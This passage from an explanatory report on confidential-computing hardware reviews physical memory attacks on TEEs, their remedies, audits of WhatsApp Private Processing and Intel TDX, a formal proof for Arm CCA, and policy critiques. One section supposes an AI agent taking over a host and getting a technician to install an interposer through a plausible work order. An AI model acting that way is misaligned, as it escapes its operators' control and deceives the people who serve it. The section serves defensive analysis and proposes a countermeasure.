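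The answer is consistent with the exclusions both companies had already published. De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, which owns the data center. Both points are right, and which one should decide a purchase depends on who has physical access to the machine.

The makers' exclusion of physical attacks is easiest to defend at a large cloud provider, whose data centers have guards and access records. These attacks require both physical access to the memory modules and administrator rights over the hypervisor, and a technician who replaces modules does not normally need those rights. A customer who mainly fears other customers or remote intruders loses little by accepting the exclusion.

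A customer who fears the provider is in a worse position, because the provider can combine the two roles whenever it chooses. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention tampering during delivery and access compelled by a government. The attacker would not have to alter many machines, since the host controls where each guest runs and could start the target on the one with the interposer.

At a small hosting firm, the same person may own the server, hold the administrator password and have the key to the room. Some blockchain networks admit any machine that passes attestation, whoever owns it and wherever it is. Chuang and colleagues point out that these networks adopted TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. In that setting, the makers' reply amounts to advising customers not to use the product this way. The advice is sound, but it removes the main reason to choose an unknown host.

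The exclusion of physical attacks gives almost no reassurance to a state checking a rival's data center, because the rival has full physical access to the machines. Even a government in a country that makes no processors could use DDRop, without the chip maker's help, to produce a valid report for a declared model while the machine ran something else. Inspectors might find an interposer that was still in a server, but a rival that had used one to steal an attestation key could remove it before the inspection and keep the key.

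### An AI agent would need somebody's hands

An AI agent that takes over a host gains the software control these attacks require, but it could not carry out any of them without a person or a robot to open the server and fit the interposer.

De Meulemeester and colleagues say that once DDRop's interposer is in place, the rest of the attack runs in software. An AI agent could do that part alone, and a person acting for it could install the interposer in one short visit. That person would not necessarily know what the interposer was for. An agent with access to a repair system might only need to file a plausible work order to have it installed.

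A company can reduce this risk without new chips by having someone outside the agent's reach approve every hardware change and a second technician check that the installed part matches the order.

### Remedies

Freshness checks would stop the replay that Battering RAM and DDRop depend on. Encryption that changes with every write would remove the repeated ciphertexts that WireTap and TEE.fail depend on. The first version of SGX had both protections through its tree of counters. Chuang and colleagues say Intel moved to deterministic encryption to increase supported memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Intel told them it cannot update the encryption engine through microcode, so servers already in use will remain exposed.

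Intel offers a cryptographic integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores, and recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode lacks freshness, so DDRop could still forge a measurement with it turned on. In their published replies to WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, neither Intel nor AMD announced a server processor that restores freshness.

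A chip maker might find it practical to guarantee freshness for a small part of memory. A guest's page tables need about 8 bytes for each 4-kilobyte page, or 2 GiB for a machine with 1 TiB. A counter tree like the first SGX's would need about 290 MiB to cover them, compared with 146 GiB for the whole memory. Covering the page tables would block the method DDRop used against TDX. Guests' own data would still be open to replay, and the extra checks would slow down some address translations.

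A tamper-evident enclosure around a server could use a seal or a sensor to show that somebody had opened it. Server memory sits in sockets so that staff can replace failed modules, but every repair would break the seal, and somebody trustworthy would have to apply a new one. That is manageable for inspectors who watch one building, but expensive for a cloud provider with a large fleet. FlexHEG's sealed enclosures were still a proposal in 2025.

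Putting memory in the same package as the processor makes the wiring between them much harder to reach. Data-center GPUs are already built this way, and none of the four teams tapped a GPU's memory. Server processors generally need far more memory than fits in a package.

Revoking keys is the quickest response to a known theft. Chip makers can already revoke a processor's certificate, and verifiers that check the maker's revocation list will then reject reports from that processor. But the maker has no reason to revoke a key if the thief keeps the theft secret, and after a revocation the thief can extract another key from another server. Revocation also does little against DDRop, which produces false reports on a genuine machine without stealing its key.

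Operators have made more progress with checking whose machine they are connected to. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects were introducing location checks and lists of approved processors after TEE.fail. Intel says owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold, and TEE Anchor is a research design for the same purpose. A company that accepts only processors on its cloud provider's list will reject a key stolen from a second-hand server, but it is still exposed to anyone who can open the servers on the list.

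## Audits, code reviews and proofs

An attack experiment tests whether an attacker could exploit one suspected weakness. Auditors and code reviewers examine a whole system for flaws, usually with the owner's help. A mathematical proof can rule out an entire class of failures if its assumptions hold.

### The WhatsApp audit

Before launching Private Processing, WhatsApp's service for running AI on protected servers, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine it. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) report in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* that six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the work in February 2025: two on the design, six on Meta's infrastructure, and four on the code of the app and the guests. The consultants could read all the source code and test live machines, and they treated Meta's engineers as possible attackers.

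The auditors did not try physical tampering, and they did not review AMD's or NVIDIA's firmware, the outside relay or Cloudflare's log monitor. The audit therefore provides evidence about how Meta used the hardware, but little evidence about whether the hardware works.

They reported 28 problems. After Meta's fixes, they checked each one again:

| After Meta's fixes | High severity | Medium | Low | Informational |
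|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Partly resolved | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Total found | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The high-severity problems were these:

| Problem | Consequence | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Guests read unmeasured settings | Host could run its own code in the guest | Resolved |
| Guests trusted unmeasured descriptions of the hardware | Host could read the guest's memory | Resolved |
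| Attestation reports were reusable | One theft of a guest's key would work indefinitely | Resolved |
| App trusted the firmware version stated in the report | Old, compromised firmware could pass as new | Resolved |
| Guests did not check the GPU's attestation | Prompts could reach an unverified GPU | Resolved |
| Transparency log did not keep its categories of entries apart | Researchers could miss some guest images | Resolved |
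| App accepted any AMD processor | A key stolen from anybody's machine would work | Partly resolved |
| Outsiders could not rebuild the guest images | Nobody outside could match an image to its source | Partly resolved |

### Inputs that the measurement missed

A launch hash does not cover a settings file that the guest reads after launch. Meta's guests read settings from a disk image supplied by the host, and neither the hardware nor the guest checked the image. One file on it set environment variables for a program that ran with full privileges. A Meta engineer with access to the host could have used the image to run extra code in the guest and copy users' messages, and the attestation report would still have been valid.

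Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the fix. The guest now accepts only letters, numbers and a few symbols in these variables, and rejects variables known to be dangerous.

The other unmeasured input was a set of ACPI tables, which list a machine's hardware for its operating system. A hostile hypervisor could have added fake devices to the tables, and the guest would have given those devices access to its private memory. Meta wrote a new bootloader that verifies the tables, so tampering with them changes the measurement.

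Hess and colleagues also found that the app trusted the firmware version stated in the report, which compromised firmware can falsify. The app now also checks the version in AMD's certificate for the signing key, which such firmware cannot change.

### A fix that a later analysis reopened

Meta's servers originally reused one attestation report for many connections. An attacker who stole a guest's TLS key once could have used the key and the report to impersonate the service from an ordinary computer from then on. Meta added a random number from the user's app to every report, and the auditors marked the problem as resolved.

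The change stops an attacker from replaying an old report, but Sardar and colleagues later found that an attacker with the stolen key could still relay a fresh one. Trail of Bits now recommends attesting to a value derived from the whole handshake. Auditors working to a deadline check whether a fix stops the attack they had in mind, so they can miss others that a protocol analyst could find by searching for every attack the protocol model allows.

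### Which machines are Meta's?

The app accepted reports from any genuine AMD processor, including ones far from Meta's data centers. Researchers had already published keys extracted from some AMD processors, and Hess and colleagues note that AMD was still issuing seven-year certificates for those chips. A dishonest engineer could therefore have used a published key without breaking into anything.

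Meta responded by publishing the identities of its authorized machines in an outside log. It plans to let clients verify a machine's identity cryptographically, which it says will fully resolve the problem.

Hess and colleagues advise against using AMD's provider-specific signing key, even though it seems a simpler way to tie every report to Meta, because one compromised processor could leak the key.

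### Singling out a user

WhatsApp's relay and anonymous tokens are supposed to stop Meta from steering a chosen person's requests to a compromised server. The auditors found three ways around them, all of medium severity. Two relied on the public keys that the app regularly fetched from Meta. Meta could have given one user a different key from everyone else's, and any request that used that key would have identified its sender. In the third, Meta's token server could have given the target a faulty token and watched for the request that failed.

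Meta fixed all three, but a weaker form of targeting remains. Each request enters Meta's network through one of about 100 regional sites, so an engineer could narrow a search to one region and match the times of requests. Meta considers such an attack difficult once many people use the service.

### What Meta left open

Meta left eight problems unresolved, all of low or informational severity. One, which the auditors rated informational, is that the model's tokenizer might leak users' text through the processor's caches. Hornetz and colleagues later recovered most of the text of test prompts from Intel guests in much this way, so a low rating can simply mean that nobody has built the attack yet.

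Meta also did not hide the length of the model's answers or switch to encryption that a future quantum computer could not break. It told the auditors it was working on the new encryption.

NCC Group audited the same service separately, mostly by reading its source code. heise online's *Writing Help* counts 21 findings from NCC Group and 28 from Trail of Bits, for a total of 49. That total counts a problem twice if both firms found it.

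The overlap between two audits can give a rough idea of how much both missed. If two firms search independently and find n₁ and n₂ problems, with m in common, the estimated number of problems is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

With 14 problems in common, N would be 42, so the firms would have found 35 and missed about seven. With seven in common, N would be 84, and they would have missed half. The estimate is crude because both firms tend to find the obvious problems, which makes N too low.

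Meta chose and paid both firms. Apple also invites outside researchers to look for flaws and pays for those they find. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that one of its researchers received $150,000 for a path traversal flaw in Private Cloud Compute. Such a flaw lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use.

### Google's reviews of Intel TDX

Google rents out TDX machines, so it has a strong interest in finding flaws in them before attackers do. Intel has twice given Google's researchers extensive help with a review.

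Google Project Zero's *Technical Report into Intel TDX* (2023) covers the first review, which examined version 1.0 before its release. The reviewers confirmed ten vulnerabilities. Logic errors were the most common type, and only two vulnerabilities involved memory errors of the kind that safer programming languages prevent. SecurityWeek describes one vulnerability in a program that Intel signs and the processor runs in a privileged mode. The program mishandled the return to untrusted software, which could have let an attacker run code in the privileged mode and compromise every guest. Intel dealt with all ten vulnerabilities before it shipped the processors.

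The second review took five months in 2025. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) covers what Intel had added since version 1.0. The main additions were live migration, which moves a running guest to another machine, and partitioning, which lets a guest contain further virtual machines.

Mistakes are easy to make in live migration, because the host carries a guest's secrets from one machine to another and they must arrive intact. The worst flaw let a hostile host change a guest's setting from "migratable" to "debug" during a move, and then read everything in the guest in decrypted form. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers' warning that this could happen after attestation, when the company in the rented-machine example would already have released its key.

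Mior and DDRop demonstrate other ways to turn on the same debugging mode. This mode is an attractive target because the processor already has the functions needed to show a guest's memory to its host, so an attacker only has to enable them.

CRN's *Intel* reports that Intel patched this flaw and four other vulnerabilities in a new version of the TDX module. Unlike the 2023 fixes, these patches depended on hosts installing an update. The reviewers also listed 35 lesser weaknesses and possible improvements.

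Microsoft has also reviewed TDX 1.5 with Intel. According to Intel, Microsoft's researchers examined 29 possible lines of attack, ending with a two-week session on site. They confirmed six vulnerabilities, three of which violated TDX's central guarantee that guests stay secret and unaltered. Both companies' reviews covered live migration and partitioning.

In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) announced further vulnerabilities in TDX firmware that could let a hostile host bypass attestation checks, read restricted registers or decrypt guest memory. These flaws weaken any argument that TDX is safer than SEV-SNP because researchers have published fewer software attacks on it. Google had already updated its machines and told most customers they did not need to act. A customer who regards the cloud provider as a possible adversary should still raise the minimum firmware version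 in its key server's policy.

### A proof for Arm CCA

Reviewers can read only a limited amount of code, and software that runs on many cores can fail when events happen in an order nobody thought to test. *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (Li, Li et al., OSDI 2022) instead proves properties of the firmware that manages Arm's realms, and a computer program checked every step of the proof.

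A proof of this kind has two parts. The first shows that the code does only what is allowed by its specification, a much shorter description of the code. The second shows that the specification is secure, meaning that the hypervisor cannot read or change a realm's memory, whatever requests it makes and in whatever order.

The usual way to express secrecy is to compare two imaginary machines that differ only in a realm's private data. Write s₁ ~ s₂ when the hypervisor cannot tell machine states s₁ and s₂ apart. The proof must show that

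if s₁ ~ s₂, then step(s₁) ~ step(s₂)

for every step the machine can take. If the private data were to influence anything the hypervisor could see, some step would break the rule.

Concurrency was the hardest part. Several cores can change the same page tables at once, and on Arm processors, one core's writes can become visible to other cores out of program order. Many earlier proofs assumed a simpler machine on which writes become visible to every core in the same order. Li and colleagues modeled Arm's looser ordering and a hypervisor with full control over memory allocation.

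The proof assumes that the processor enforces the granule protection table and that memory returns what the firmware wrote. Physical attacks on memory, such as DDRop, break the second assumption, so the proof does not cover them. It also does not cover side channels or guarantee that a realm will run. Any later change to the firmware needs a new proof.

Amazon Web Services has since made a similar claim about its own software. In December 2025 it announced its Graviton5 processor together with the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small piece of code that separates virtual machines from one another and from Amazon's staff. Amazon says it has proved this isolation mathematically. The proof should reassure customers who worry about bugs, but those who distrust Amazon also need to know that the machine is running the proven code, and the evidence for that comes from Amazon's hardware.

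### Which method would have caught which flaw

The three methods look at different parts of a system, as four known flaws illustrate.

| Flaw | Audit of a deployed service | Review of the trusted firmware | Proof about the trusted firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's unmeasured settings | Found it | Would miss it, because the fault was in the guest | Would miss it for the same reason |
| TDX guest switched to debugging during migration | Unlikely to find it | Found it | Would catch it if the proof covered migration |
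| Fabricked's diverted writes on AMD | Unlikely to find it | Could find it if reviewers questioned the routing | Would miss it if the proof assumed that writes reach memory |
| DDRop's dropped writes | Would find it only by testing the hardware | Could note the missing freshness check | Would miss it under the same assumption |

Fabricked shows that proofs are not enough on their own, because their assumptions also have to be tested by experiment. AMD's security processor could have run flawless firmware and still lost control of the table, because the hardware sent the processor's writes elsewhere.

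Proofs are well suited to the small trusted layers in TDX and CCA, where one mistake exposes every guest. They are much less practical for an inference server with millions of lines of code that changes every week. For that software, a company has to rely on repeated audits and on tests of what happens when the host misbehaves. Trail of Bits thinks such tests would have caught many of WhatsApp's problems.

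### The case against TEEs in encrypted messaging

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the participants' devices can read them. If a participant asks for a summary, the text has to leave that device for a server. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, question whether a protected server is good enough. AI that runs entirely on a phone worries them less, because end-to-end encryption offers mathematical guarantees that the company cannot read a message, and server-side AI makes those guarantees less clear.

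*Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages*, published by Tech Policy Press, similarly concludes that TEEs cannot match the strict guarantees of end-to-end encryption. It distinguishes a user who pastes a message into a chatbot from an app that sends it automatically. The user may be breaking a confidence, but an app that promises end-to-end encryption has to keep that promise.

dkg, in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, considers confidential computing especially shaky against an adversary as powerful as Meta. His article for the American Civil Liberties Union, also carried by ACLU of Oregon, explains that a user depends on three promises at once: that data cannot leave the machine, that the machine runs the expected software, and that the user can verify its state from a distance.

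The Trail of Bits audit partly supports the critics. Hess and colleagues list threats that the service does not try to stop by technical means or that fell outside their review. For example, without breaking any encryption, a Meta engineer could physically attack a production server, someone at the relay company could help Meta identify users, or someone at Cloudflare could help Meta sign a false log entry.

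Meta's answer is largely to give users choices. In *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025), it promises that the AI features will be optional, that the app will show when it uses them, and that people can exclude their most sensitive chats. The last promise is important because when one participant requests a summary, everyone else's messages are also sent to the server. Meta also points to the outside audits.

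These replies do not remove the difference the critics describe. Breaking end-to-end encryption in transit would require solving a problem mathematicians believe is infeasible, while researchers have broken TEEs with cheap equipment. Private Processing is still far better than sending the same messages to an ordinary server. It is a poor choice for a journalist protecting a source, but it makes sense for people who would use a cloud chatbot anyway.

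### Security and sovereignty in Germany

Governments that buy cloud services are also concerned about how much control they keep. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, assesses this separately from security. According to heise online's *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign*, the BSI's existing C5 catalog covers the security of cloud services, while newer criteria cover independence from foreign companies. KPMG's *BSI C3A cloud sovereignty measurable for the first time* calls the new catalog C3A, dates it to April 2026, and describes the underlying worry as "cyber dominance", a supplier's lasting influence over its customers' systems and data.

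Confidential computing meets such criteria only in part. It can reduce a German ministry's dependence on an American cloud company, but the ministry would still depend on an American chip maker. Apple's rule that attestation must rest on two independent vendors would help against one dishonest supplier, but it would do less for a government worried about American law if both vendors were American.

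In *Confidential Cloud Computing*, the DSK, the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, observes that a cloud operator has physical access to its machines and many ways to manipulate them. The DSK wants any assessment to distinguish between groups of the operator's staff. A technician who can open a server poses different risks from an administrator who can only log in to it, and memory encryption protects much better against the administrator.
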